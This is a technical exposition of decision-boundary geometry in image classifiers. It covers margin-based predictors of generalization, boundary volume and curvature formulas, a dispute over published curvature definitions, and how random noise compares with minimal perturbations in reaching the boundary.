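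A classifier can have large margins on its training images and still generalize poorly. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, give 0.22 as the smallest maximum-norm distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image in that norm therefore keeps its boundary at least 0.11 from every training image, more than three times the 8/255 perturbation limit common in adversarial training, but it is poor at recognizing new photographs.

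Margins might still be informative about the networks that people actually train. Jiang and colleagues tested this by predicting the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy, from margins on the training images alone:

1. For each correctly classified training image, estimate the distance to the boundary with the highest-scoring rival class, at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers, using the one-step formula.
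2. Divide each layer's distances by the square root of the total variance of that layer's values, which removes the scaling problem.
3. Summarize each layer's distribution by five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and a lower and an upper limit beyond which values count as outliers.
4. Take logarithms of the resulting 20 numbers and fit a linear regression that predicts the gap.

They fitted the regression separately for three collections of networks, which differed in width, normalization, weight penalties and other settings. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the gap that the regression accounts for. The adjusted values correct for the number of predictors, and the held-out values come from networks left out of the fit. CIFAR-100 has images like those of CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

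| Networks | Count | Adjusted, four layers | Adjusted, input only | Held-out, four layers | Held-out, input only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Together, the margins at four layers predict the generalization gap very well. Input margins alone do almost as well in one collection but are useless in another. Normalization helps, but less than the choice of layers. Without it, the adjusted values for four layers are 0.89, 0.82 and 0.95.

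A regression can use a predictor in either direction, so the high fit doesn't show that larger margins go with smaller generalization gaps. In the convolutional collection, the input layer's lower quartile has a coefficient of 0.46, its median −1.60 and its upper quartile 2.41. These quantities rise and fall together, so the individual signs are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues also plot a network with 55% test accuracy beside one with 85%. The more accurate network has larger margins at the hidden layers but slightly smaller ones at the input.

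### A harder test

The 2020 competition "Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning" allows a stricter comparison. Its 550 trained networks are divided into eight tasks, which draw on six image datasets. The networks in a task were trained on the same data but with different settings. Competitors had the networks and their training data, but no test data, and had to produce one number per network that ranked the networks in each task by generalization gap. All the networks reached about the same near-zero training loss, so ranking them by gap is nearly the same as ranking them by test accuracy. Because no regression is fitted to set the sign of a measure's effect, a margin measure succeeds only if larger margins go with better generalization.

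Mouton and colleagues averaged the margins of up to 5,000 correctly classified training images per network, then ranked the networks by average margin and compared that ranking with the one by test accuracy. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For plain input margins, the correlation averaged 0.24 over the eight tasks, so the margins ordered about 62% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was negative in two tasks.

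That figure came from the one-step estimate. With a more accurate iterative version of DeepFool, the average dropped to 0.09. If distance to the boundary were what mattered, the more accurate estimate should have predicted better, so part of the one-step estimate's modest success must come from something else. Mouton's 2024 thesis similarly concludes that in many cases a large margin correlates only weakly with performance on new data.

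### Constrained margins

Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction of the nearest decision boundary. The border pixels of MNIST images are black in every training image. If the shortest path to the boundary brightens those pixels, its length reveals little about how the network will treat new digits, whose borders will also be black. They therefore measure distance only along directions in which the training images vary a lot.

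They find these directions by principal component analysis, which produces perpendicular directions of unit length, ordered by how much the data vary along each. With the first $m$ of them, $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the search may only visit points of the form

$$\hat{x} = x + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \beta_i\, p_i .$$

If $P$ is the matrix with these directions as rows, $P\nabla F$ contains the slope of $F$ along each, and the one-step estimate becomes

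$$d_P(x) = \frac{|F(x)|}{\|P\,\nabla F(x)\|_2}.$$

The denominator can't exceed $\|\nabla F\|_2$, so the constraint never makes this estimate smaller. In the affine example, suppose $w$ has components of equal size along all 3,072 principal directions. The projection of $w$ onto five of them then has norm $20\sqrt{5/3072} = 0.81$, so the constraint raises the distance from 0.1 to 2.5.

The final measure is computed iteratively. Each round projects the gradients onto the chosen directions, finds the nearest linearized boundary, moves a quarter of the way to it and clips the image to the valid range. Clipping matters more here than for plain margins because the constrained steps are longer. It raised the correlation on Fashion-MNIST from 0.47 to 0.60 but left the average for plain margins almost unchanged. The number of directions is chosen at the bend in a plot of variance against rank. This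 gave only 3 to 8 directions for images with hundreds or thousands of pixels. Class labels are not used to select the directions.

The table gives the rank correlations with test accuracy. Batch normalization, which distinguishes the two CINIC-10 tasks, rescales a layer's activations during training.

| Task | Constrained | Plain input | First hidden layer | All hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
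| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| CINIC-10, batch normalization | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| CINIC-10, no batch normalization | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
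| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Constrained margins come first in six of the eight tasks and order about 83% of pairs correctly on average. The comparison isn't quite even, because the hidden margins use the one-step estimate, as iterating at the hidden layers would take too much computation. When both use one step, constrained margins still average 0.58, against 0.51 for the first hidden layer. But the choice of hidden layers favours the hidden margins, since Mouton and colleagues tried four selections and kept the two that did best.

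Tuning is unlikely to explain the result. Mouton and colleagues developed the method using only the first four tasks in the table. On the last four, constrained margins average 0.68, compared with 0.36 for margins at the first hidden layer and 0.06 for plain input margins. The competition scored entries by how much information they give about the generalization gap beyond what the training settings give. Constrained margins score 27.0 on the last four tasks, compared with 22.9 for the winning team's best method.

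The correlation also depends on which directions are used. When Mouton and colleagues replaced the leading directions with blocks of ten from further down the list, the correlation gradually fell, and in the CIFAR-10 task it became negative. As they enlarged the subspace towards the full input space, the correlation fell to that of plain margins.

Constrained margins are hard to compare across networks of different depths. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, margin is clearly related to accuracy both for those with two convolutional layers and for those with six, but the relation differs between the two groups. Even where margins predict accuracy well, they may not cause it. Mouton and colleagues cite earlier work by Elsayed and colleagues, whose loss function enlarged margins at the input and hidden layers without significantly improving test accuracy. No one has yet tried this with constrained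 margins.

### Average distance and network size

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, return to the plain, unconstrained distance and relate it to the number of parameters. They define the class stability $S$ of a classifier as its expected distance to the boundary over the data distribution. In the table of ten images this corresponds to 0.19, since misclassified images keep their distances.

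Their main theorem concerns two classes, $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions and a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of classifiers with $\log|\mathcal{F}| \ge n$. The logarithm stands in for the number of parameters, because $p$ parameters stored at fixed precision can encode a number of networks exponential in $p$. The theorem also makes some mild technical assumptions and two substantial ones. One is that even the best classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ has an error rate $R^*$ of at least $\varepsilon$ on new data ($\varepsilon$ is an error rate here, not a perturbation size), for instance because some labels are wrong. The other is isoperimetry: any function whose value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance must be nearly constant over the data, with

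$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

Then, for large enough $n$ and with high probability, every classifier whose training error is at least $\varepsilon$ below $R^*$ has a class stability $S$ below the larger of two numbers,

$$S_1 = \frac{3K\sqrt{c\ln|\mathcal{F}|}}{\varepsilon\sqrt{nd}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_2 = \sqrt{\frac{8c\,\ln(6K/\varepsilon)}{d}},$$

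where $K$ is a constant whose value the theorem leaves open. A classifier that fits noisy labels this well can have a large average distance only if $\mathcal{F}$ is very large. To keep the bound from shrinking as $d$ grows, the number of parameters has to be of order $nd$. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, that is about 154 million, give or take the unknown constant. If the images fill only a low-dimensional surface, the dimension of that surface takes the place of $d$ and the requirement is much weaker.

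The proof starts from the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input changes this distance by at most the length of the move, so by isoperimetry the distance varies by only about $\sqrt{c/d}$ over most of the data. A classifier whose average distance is well above $\sqrt{c/d}$ must therefore give nearly all inputs the same label, so it fits noisy labels poorly. Only a very large set of classifiers is likely to contain one that fits them well.

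The same step shows that the assumption is strong, because a single isoperimetric distribution can't contain two equally common classes that both lie far from the boundary. Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures of such distributions. A mixture could have one distribution for each class, which seems closer to real image data.

The theorem is also one-sided, in that it limits how large the average distance can be in a small network but doesn't imply that the distance will be large in a large network. von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks of various widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional ones on CIFAR-10, to at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated each distance by attacking the image with perturbations of increasing size, taken from a fixed list, until the label changed, so their distances are upper bounds. The average distance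 grew with width and eventually levelled off. Test accuracy followed the same pattern, but the norms of the weights, a traditional measure of complexity, did not.

These experiments don't test the figure of $nd$ parameters. The widest fully connected CIFAR-10 network had eight hidden layers of 2,048 units, or about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of the 154 million that $nd$ gives. These fully connected networks also reached only about 50% test accuracy. The results can be consistent with the competition data, where plain margins predicted little, because the competition varied many training settings at once. Within one architecture that varies mainly in width, average distance and accuracy can rise together even if the relation doesn't hold more widely.

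### The volume of the boundary

Burfitt and colleagues measure the volume of the decision boundary near the data, instead of its distance from the data. They expect a network with a simple, smooth boundary to have less volume there and to generalize better. "Volume" here means the size of the surface in its own $d-1$ dimensions, the counterpart of length for a curve in the plane.

Researchers cannot compute this volume directly for a trained network, so they estimate the size of a thin layer around the boundary. A 1939 formula by Hermann Weyl gives the volume of the region within distance $\varepsilon$ of a smooth surface. For small $\varepsilon$, it is $2\varepsilon$ times the surface's own volume, plus terms in higher powers of $\varepsilon$ that depend on curvature. For a circle of radius 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the region is a ring with area $\pi(1.01^2 - 0.99^2) = 0.126$, which is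 0.02 times the circumference.

To estimate the layer's volume, Burfitt and colleagues draw 100,000 random points from a region and count the share for which a fast-gradient-sign step of size $\varepsilon$ changes the label. This share amounts to one value of the distribution of distances, at a very small $\varepsilon$, but for random points instead of real images. They report results for two regions. One consists of cubes around the training images, within 0.2 of each image in the maximum norm (0.05 for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10). The other consists of similar cubes around boundary points that lie on straight lines between training images of different classes.

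A random point in a cube that extends 0.2 in each direction from a CIFAR-10 image is typically at a Euclidean distance of 6.4 from the image, while the nearest boundary of a normally trained network is often only about 0.1 from the image. The measurement therefore describes the boundary around heavily noised copies of the images.

Weyl's formula is proven for smooth surfaces, but the rectified linear networks in the experiments have boundaries made of flat pieces with edges. Burfitt and colleagues argue that the flat pieces approximate a smooth surface. The attack can also miss a nearby boundary, which makes the estimated volume too small. They do not prove a link between volume and generalization, and support it only with experiments.

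Those experiments varied dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, with ten networks trained at each of six rates. For convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the volume around the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume between classes generally increased with dropout, even over the range where accuracy was improving. The paper's summary, that volume is inversely proportional to accuracy in convolutional networks, therefore holds only roughly, and only around the training images. The pattern was less stable for fully connected networks. On MNIST, the volume between classes fell steadily with dropout under the optimizer stochastic gradient descent and rose steadily under Adam, another standard optimizer, although the best test accuracy came at a dropout rate of around 0.1 with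 both.

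## Boundary curvature: definitions and formulas

The curvature of a plane curve at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. A circle of radius 0.5 has curvature 2, and a straight line has curvature 0. Curvature has units of one over length, so rescaling pixel values from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 0 to 255 divides every curvature by 255. The product of curvature and distance to the boundary has no units, so it is the same on any scale.

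A decision boundary for CIFAR-10 has 3,071 dimensions, and researchers have extended the definition of curvature to such surfaces in two ways. One gives a single number for the entire boundary, and the other gives 3,071 numbers at every point. Papers call both "curvature", although their results can be completely inconsistent.

### The largest ball that fits

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, fit balls against the boundary. At a boundary point $p$ between classes $i$ and $j$, let $q_i(p)$ be the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary at $p$ and lies entirely in the region where $f_i > f_j$. Let $q_j(p)$ be the same radius on the other side. The curvature of the boundary $\mathcal{B}$ is then

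$$\kappa(\mathcal{B}) = \frac{1}{\inf_{p \in \mathcal{B}} \min\big(q_i(p),\, q_j(p)\big)},$$

so the tightest spot anywhere on the boundary determines the result. A hyperplane has curvature 0, because balls of any size fit against it, and a sphere of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$. The number is never negative and contains no information about direction.

A distant part of the boundary can also limit the size of the ball. Suppose class $i$ occupies the space between two parallel planes 0.2 apart. The largest ball that fits between them has radius 0.1, so the curvature is 10 even though both planes are flat.

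The definition covers one pair of classes at a time because the full decision boundary can have a sharp corner where three classes meet, even if the classifier is affine. No ball fits into a corner, so the curvature would be infinite. The pairwise boundary $F = 0$ avoids these corners, but it continues into regions where a third class has the highest score, and any bends there also count towards the curvature.

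It is hard to measure $\kappa(\mathcal{B})$ for a trained network. Any sample of boundary points gives only a lower bound, because the boundary may bend more sharply elsewhere. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge this and draw two-dimensional slices instead.

### Principal curvatures at a point

Principal curvatures describe how the boundary bends at a single point $z$. For a direction $v$ tangent to the boundary at $z$, the plane containing $v$ and the normal cuts the boundary in a curve, and the curvature of that curve at $z$ is the normal curvature in direction $v$. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) defines the first principal curvature as the largest normal curvature over all $v$. Each later one is the largest among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones, which gives $d-1$ principal curvatures in total.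 For example, a cylinder of radius $R$ has principal curvatures $1/R$ around its axis and 0 along it.

The principal curvatures $\kappa_l$ and their directions $v_l$ determine the curvature in every other direction. The curvature along a unit vector $v$ is the weighted average $\sum_l \kappa_l (v \cdot v_l)^2$.

The cutting plane has to contain the normal to the boundary. An oblique slice generally exaggerates the curvature, just as a slice through a sphere that misses the centre shows a smaller circle. The minimal perturbation is normal to the boundary at the nearest boundary point, so slices that contain it avoid this error there. Fawzi and colleagues use such slices in their 2016 paper.

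A ball that touches the boundary at $z$ can't have a radius above $1/|\kappa_l|$ on the side towards which the boundary bends. The ball-based curvature $\kappa(\mathcal{B})$ is therefore at least as large as the magnitude of every principal curvature at every point. It can still be large when all the principal curvatures are small, as the parallel sheets show, so small principal curvatures near a thousand test images don't establish that $\kappa(\mathcal{B})$ is small.

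*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses an intermediate notion of curvature. Its theorem is about universal perturbations, single changes that alter the labels of most images. The theorem assumes that, within a set distance of the image, the boundary in each relevant cut stays inside a disk of radius $1/\kappa$. This constrains the boundary over a neighbourhood, whereas a principal curvature describes it at one point.

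### Which sign is positive

Here, positive curvature means that the boundary bends towards the data point, so the centre of the best-fitting circle is on that side. The curvature of a spherical boundary of radius $R$ is $+1/R$ for a point inside it and $-1/R$ for a point outside. Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. and Paiton et al. use the same convention. This convention suits the study of perturbations because a boundary that curves around a point is easier to reach in neighbouring directions than a flat one at the same distance.

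Other papers assign signs differently. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) calls curvature positive when the boundary bends towards the positive class, so the sign doesn't depend on which side the data point is on. Poole and colleagues describe positive curvature as bending towards the gradient, but their formula gives the opposite sign. For the circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1 = 0$, the gradient points outward and the circle bends inward, yet the formula returns $+1$.

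The sign of the curvature also depends on the order of subtraction. In their 2017 paper on classification regions, Fawzi and colleagues define $F$ as the predicted class's score minus the rival's, so their curvature formula is positive when the boundary bends away from the image. The paper's algorithm for detecting adversarial examples subtracts the scores in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.

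### A limit at the nearest boundary point

Let $z$ be the boundary point nearest to an image $x$, at distance $\Delta$, and let the boundary have curvature $\kappa$ there in direction $v$. A small distance $t$ along $v$, the boundary has moved towards the image by about $\kappa t^2/2$. The squared distance from the image to this new boundary point is

$$t^2 + \Big(\Delta - \frac{\kappa t^2}{2}\Big)^2 \approx \Delta^2 + (1 - \kappa\Delta)\,t^2.$$

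If $\kappa\Delta$ were greater than 1, the new point would be nearer to the image than $z$, which contradicts the choice of $z$. Every principal curvature at the nearest boundary point is therefore at most $1/\Delta$, so any positive curvature there has a radius of at least $\Delta$. Negative curvature has no such limit because it bends the boundary away from the image.

In the earlier ellipse example, DeepFool and a search back ended at (1, 0), at distance 0.5. The ellipse has curvature 4 there, twice the limit of $1/0.5 = 2$, so a nearer boundary point must exist. The same comparison can detect failed searches on real networks. At a distance of 0.1, a curvature above 10 in a smooth network shows that the search missed a nearer point.

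The limit applies only to the nearest boundary point in the full input space, so it may not hold if the search was restricted to valid pixel values or excluded certain directions. For example, Paiton and colleagues search for more boundary points perpendicular to the directions they have already found, and the curvature at these points can exceed the limit.

### The formula

Let $\gamma(t)$ be a path along the boundary that passes through $z$ at unit speed in direction $v$. Since $F$ stays at zero along the path, its second derivative with respect to $t$ is zero, which gives

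$$v^\top H v + \nabla F \cdot \gamma'' = 0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives of $F$. At unit speed, the component of the acceleration $\gamma''$ along the unit normal is the normal curvature. The unit normal $n = \nabla F/\|\nabla F\|_2$ points towards the image's side, where $F$ is positive, so bending in that direction counts as positive. Dividing by the gradient's norm gives

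$$\kappa(z, v) = n \cdot \gamma'' = -\frac{v^\top H v}{\|\nabla F\|_2}.$$

To get all the principal curvatures at once, remove the normal component from every vector with the projection $P = I - nn^\top$. The principal curvatures are eigenvalues of

$$S = -\frac{P H P}{\|\nabla F\|_2}.$$

This matrix has $d$ eigenvalues, but the boundary has only $d-1$ principal curvatures. The extra eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector is the normal $n$, because $Pn = 0$. The formula requires $F$ to be twice differentiable at $z$ with a nonzero gradient.

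A sphere provides a simple test. For an image inside a sphere of radius $R$, take $F = R^2 - \|x\|_2^2$. On the boundary the gradient has norm $2R$ and $H = -2I$, so $S = P/R$. Its eigenvalues are $1/R$, repeated $d-1$ times, which is the curvature of the sphere, and 0 for the normal. The function $F = R - \|x\|_2$ has the same boundary and gives the same curvatures, although its gradient has norm 1 and its Hessian is different.

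Without the division by $\|\nabla F\|_2$, the formula fails this test. If $F = R^2 - \|x\|_2^2$, the matrix $-PHP$ has the eigenvalue 2 for a sphere of any radius. Multiplying $F$ by 10 does not move the boundary but raises that eigenvalue to 20. A network with larger scores would therefore seem to have a more curved boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues include the division by the gradient's norm in their theorem but leave it out in their experiments. This doesn't affect the signs of their curvatures or the ranking of directions at a single point. However, it gives more weight to images where $F$ is steep when they average over images, and it means the values can't be compared between networks. Fawzi and colleagues (2017) avoid the problem in one measurement by dividing the curvature in a chosen direction by the average magnitude of the curvature in random directions, which cancels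 the gradient's norm.

### The dispute over published formulas

The published formulas differ in whether they divide by the gradient's norm and whether they build $P$ from the unit normal. The table shows three of them applied to the sphere, with signs converted to the convention used here.

| Formula as printed | Eigenvalues for $F = R^2 - \|x\|_2^2$ | After multiplying $F$ by 10 |
|---|---|---|
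| Poole and colleagues: divided, unit normal in $P$ | $1/R$; one 0 | $1/R$; one 0 |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017): not divided, $P$ described as a projection | 2; one 0 | 20; one 0 |
| Fawzi and colleagues (2017): divided, $P = I - \nabla F \nabla F^\top$ | $1/R$; one $(1-4R^2)^2/R$ | $1/R$; one $(1-400R^2)^2/R$ |

Paiton and colleagues claim that their method corrects inaccuracies in earlier work, including Poole and colleagues' formula. They computed curvatures for spheres in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions with radii of 0.1, 1 and 10, and averaged the absolute difference between each computed value and the true curvature, $1/R$. Their method was accurate to rounding error. Poole and colleagues' formula had average errors between 0.01 and 5. A version with an unnormalized $P$, which they take from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, had average errors between 0.64 and 150,000.

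However, all nine errors for the formula of Poole and colleagues equal $1/(dR)$, the average error when $d-1$ eigenvalues are exactly right and the zero eigenvalue for the normal counts as wrong. That zero isn't a principal curvature, and leaving it out removes the error, so the formula passes the sphere test. On CIFAR-10 it would return 3,071 correct values and one spurious zero.

The derivation by Paiton and colleagues also supports the formula they criticize. They show that the curvature along tangent vectors is, up to sign, the second derivative of $F$ divided by the gradient's norm. They then write the boundary as the graph of a function $g$, which gives one coordinate in terms of the others, and compute the curvature from the derivatives of $g$. If the coordinates are rotated so that this one runs along the gradient, the slopes of $g$ at $z$ are zero. The curvature then reduces to the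 matrix of second derivatives within the tangent plane divided by $\|\nabla F\|_2$, which is the matrix of Poole and colleagues without its zero row and column.

Poole and colleagues project the Hessian using the normal to the decision boundary. Paiton and colleagues object that this can't be enough because the boundary and the graph of $F$ have different normals. The graph is the surface in $d+1$ dimensions whose height above each input is $F$, and the boundary is its contour at height zero. The normals do differ, but this doesn't affect the formula because it uses the boundary's normal. A second test by Paiton and colleagues measures the curvature of a hyperboloid that is a graph, so it doesn't show whether the formula works for a decision boundary.

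Their criticism is justified for a formula that omits the division or actually uses an unnormalized $P$. With an unnormalized $P$, a gradient of norm 20 would multiply the normal component of every vector by $1 - 400 = -399$ instead of removing it. An average over random directions would then weight the second derivative along the normal about 159,000 times as heavily as the second derivative along any one tangent direction. But the unnormalized expression may only be a slip in notation, since Fawzi and colleagues describe $P$ as a projection onto the tangent space, and this is true only if the gradient has norm 1.

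Paiton and colleagues also report larger errors for this version than the printed formula implies. For a circle of radius 1, the formula gives eigenvalues of 1 and 9, a mean error of 4, but they list 24. Their test code may therefore not have implemented the printed formula. They acknowledge that the curvatures in the earlier papers may be correct for the cases studied there.

### Networks with creases

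The boundary of a network with rectified linear units (ReLUs) consists of flat pieces joined at creases. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that the curvature of such a boundary is zero or undefined everywhere. Software that computes exact derivatives returns $H = 0$, even if many small creases together make the boundary bend like a sphere.

A common solution is to replace the second derivative by a finite difference:

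$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla F(z + hv) - \nabla F(z)}{h}.$$

This measures how much the gradient changes over a step of length $h$, so it implicitly treats the boundary as smooth. The result depends on $h$. For example, suppose the boundary is a regular polygon with 100 sides drawn around a circle of radius 1, and the step starts from the middle of a side. Here $F(x) = 1 - \max_k n_k \cdot x$, where $n_k$ is the outward unit normal of side $k$. The circle has curvature 1.

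| Step $h$ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated curvature | 0 | 1.57 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The smallest step stays on one side of the polygon, so the measured curvature is zero. The largest step goes well past the region where the circle is close to its tangent. The error is even worse from a starting point right beside a corner, where a step of 0.001 across the corner gives a curvature of about 63. The step has to be long compared with the flat pieces but short compared with the radius of the overall bend, and for a trained network neither length is known in advance. A curvature reported for a ReLU network is therefore hard to interpret without the step size.

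The alternative is to use a smooth activation function. Poole and colleagues studied networks with random weights and smooth activations. Paiton and colleagues trained their networks from scratch with exponential linear units (ELUs), which keep positive inputs $u$ and replace negative ones with $e^u - 1$. They report that this had little effect on accuracy with or without adversarial perturbations. The ELU is not twice differentiable at $u = 0$, where its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0, although they describe it as twice differentiable. Its first derivative is continuous, so the boundary has no creases wherever the gradient is nonzero, and the Hessian exists almost everywhere. A ReLU network trained on the same data may have different curvatures from those measured in the ELU network.

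### Computing curvature without the full Hessian

For an ImageNet network with 150,528 inputs, the Hessian has about 23 billion entries. Researchers avoid building it by computing only its products with vectors. For a fixed vector $v$, the product $v \cdot \nabla F$ is a single number, and differentiating it with respect to the input gives

$$\nabla(v \cdot \nabla F) = Hv.$$

This costs only a small multiple of one gradient computation. For ReLU networks, the finite difference above provides the product instead. Applying $S$ to a vector then takes four steps:

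1. Subtract the vector's component along $n$.
2. Multiply the result by $H$, using the product above.
3. Subtract the component along $n$ again.
4. Divide by $-\|\nabla F\|_2$.

One such product gives the curvature in any chosen direction. Repeatedly applying $S$ to a random vector and rescaling the result to length 1 usually turns the vector towards the principal direction whose curvature is largest in magnitude. Computing every principal curvature at a CIFAR-10 boundary point takes about 3,000 products, and Fawzi and colleagues call this intractable for large datasets.

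They therefore estimate the average curvature by drawing random unit vectors $v$ and averaging $v^\top S v$. The expected value is the sum of the principal curvatures divided by $d$, which is almost exactly their mean when $d$ is large. Their detection algorithm evaluates $S$ at the image itself to avoid searching for a boundary point. This gives the curvature of the level surface of $F$ through the image rather than that of the boundary. For example, if the boundary is a circle of radius 1 and the image is halfway between the centre and the edge, it gives 2 instead of 1. The approximation is good only when the distance to the boundary is small compared with the radius of curvature.

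Another way to save computation is to measure curvature only within an $m$-dimensional subspace. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, computing the $m \times m$ matrix $Q^\top S Q$ takes only $m$ matrix-vector products with $S$. Its eigenvalues lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $S$, so this method can underestimate the strongest curvature but can't overestimate it. Paiton and colleagues use it to compare random subspaces with adversarial ones. For their larger network, they had to limit the measurements to 10 images and 8-dimensional subspaces.

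Some studies instead look for directions in which the boundary bends near many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues average the projected Hessians at 100 boundary points and take the eigenvectors of the average. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* calls such shared directions "principal directions". It uses "principal curvature" for the mean curvature along each one, after projecting the direction onto the tangent plane at every point. These means can be much smaller than the principal curvatures at individual points, because the boundary can bend strongly in different directions near different images.

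## Worst-case noise against random noise

If a chosen perturbation of length 0.1 changes the label a network gives an input, random noise many times as long usually leaves the label unchanged. Even a flat decision boundary produces this gap. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly parallel to the boundary, so random noise moves the input very little towards it.

### One random direction

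In the affine example the boundary is at distance $\Delta = 0.1$, has unit normal $n$, and $d = 3{,}072$. Moving a distance $t$ along a unit vector $v$ changes the distance to the boundary by $t\,|n \cdot v|$. The line through the input in direction $v$ therefore meets the boundary at

$$t = \frac{\Delta}{|n \cdot v|},$$

on whichever side of the input leads towards it.

If $v$ is random, the squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages $1/d$. Rotating the axes so that one runs along $n$ doesn't change this, so $(n \cdot v)^2$ also averages $1/d$. The typical size of $n \cdot v$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the typical distance to the boundary along $v$ is $\sqrt{d}\,\Delta$, or $55.4 \times 0.1 = 5.5$. A random change of this length alters each pixel value by about 0.1, or 25 brightness steps, which is easy to see.

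The distance varies a lot from one random direction to the next, because $n \cdot v$ is approximately normally distributed and often close to zero. About 32% of random lines meet the boundary within 5.5. The median distance is 8.2, and for one line in twenty the distance is more than 88. The calculation also doesn't account for the limits on pixel values, which noise this strong would often exceed.

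### Semi-random noise

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues introduced an intermediate case called semi-random noise. They draw a random $m$-dimensional subspace $\mathcal{S}$ and look for the shortest perturbation within it that changes the label. When $m = 1$, the perturbation lies along a single random direction, and when $m = d$, it is the minimal perturbation.

For an affine boundary, its length depends on the projection $P_\mathcal{S}\, n$ of the normal onto the subspace, as with constrained margins:

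$$\Delta_\mathcal{S} = \frac{\Delta}{\|P_\mathcal{S}\, n\|_2}.$$

Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace is the same, up to a rotation, as keeping the first $m$ coordinates of a random unit vector. The squares of these coordinates add up to $m/d$ on average, so $\Delta_\mathcal{S}$ is about $\sqrt{d/m}\,\Delta$. For $m = 30$, which is 1% of the dimensions, that is $10.1 \times 0.1 = 1.0$, so a search confined to the subspace needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum length.

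The result also becomes more predictable as $m$ grows, because the sum of many squared coordinates varies less in proportion to its size. For $m = 30$, 90% of subspaces give a distance between 0.84 and 1.29. Fawzi and colleagues prove bounds of this kind. For a given $\delta$ and one rival class, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\Delta \;\le\; \Delta_\mathcal{S} \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\Delta,$$

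where $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on $m$ and $\delta$ but not on $d$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the two outer factors $\sqrt{\zeta_1}$ and $\sqrt{\zeta_2}$ are 0.31 and 33 for $m = 1$, and 0.90 and 1.13 for $m = 250$.

### How curvature shortens random distances

Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius 1 instead of a plane, and the input is inside it, 0.9 from the centre and still 0.1 from the surface. A line from the input perpendicular to the normal meets the sphere at a distance of $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} = 0.44$, and the typical tilt of $1/\sqrt{d}$ towards the boundary shortens this to 0.42. Random noise would need to be only about four times as long as the minimal perturbation, instead of 55 times.

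Much gentler bending matters too. Over a distance $t$, a sphere of radius $R$ curves towards the line by about $t^2/(2R)$. At $t = \sqrt{d}\,\Delta$, the sphere has curved by $\Delta$ if $R = d\Delta/2$, which is 154 in the example. A sphere of that radius lowers the typical random distance from 5.5 to 3.4, even though the longest diagonal of the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images is only 55. In an $m$-dimensional subspace the perturbation is shorter, so the boundary curves less over its length, and the radius at which it curves by $\Delta$ is $m$ times smaller.

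The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues for curved boundaries has a condition with the same dependence on $m/d$. Let $\kappa$ be their ball-based curvature of the boundary between two classes. If

$$\kappa\,\Delta \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\,\frac{m}{d},$$

then, with probability at least $1 - 4\delta$,

$$\Big(1 - 0.625\,\kappa\Delta\,\zeta_2 \frac{d}{m}\Big)\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta_\mathcal{S}}{\Delta} \;\le\; \Big(1 + 2.25\,\kappa\Delta\,\zeta_2 \frac{d}{m}\Big)\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

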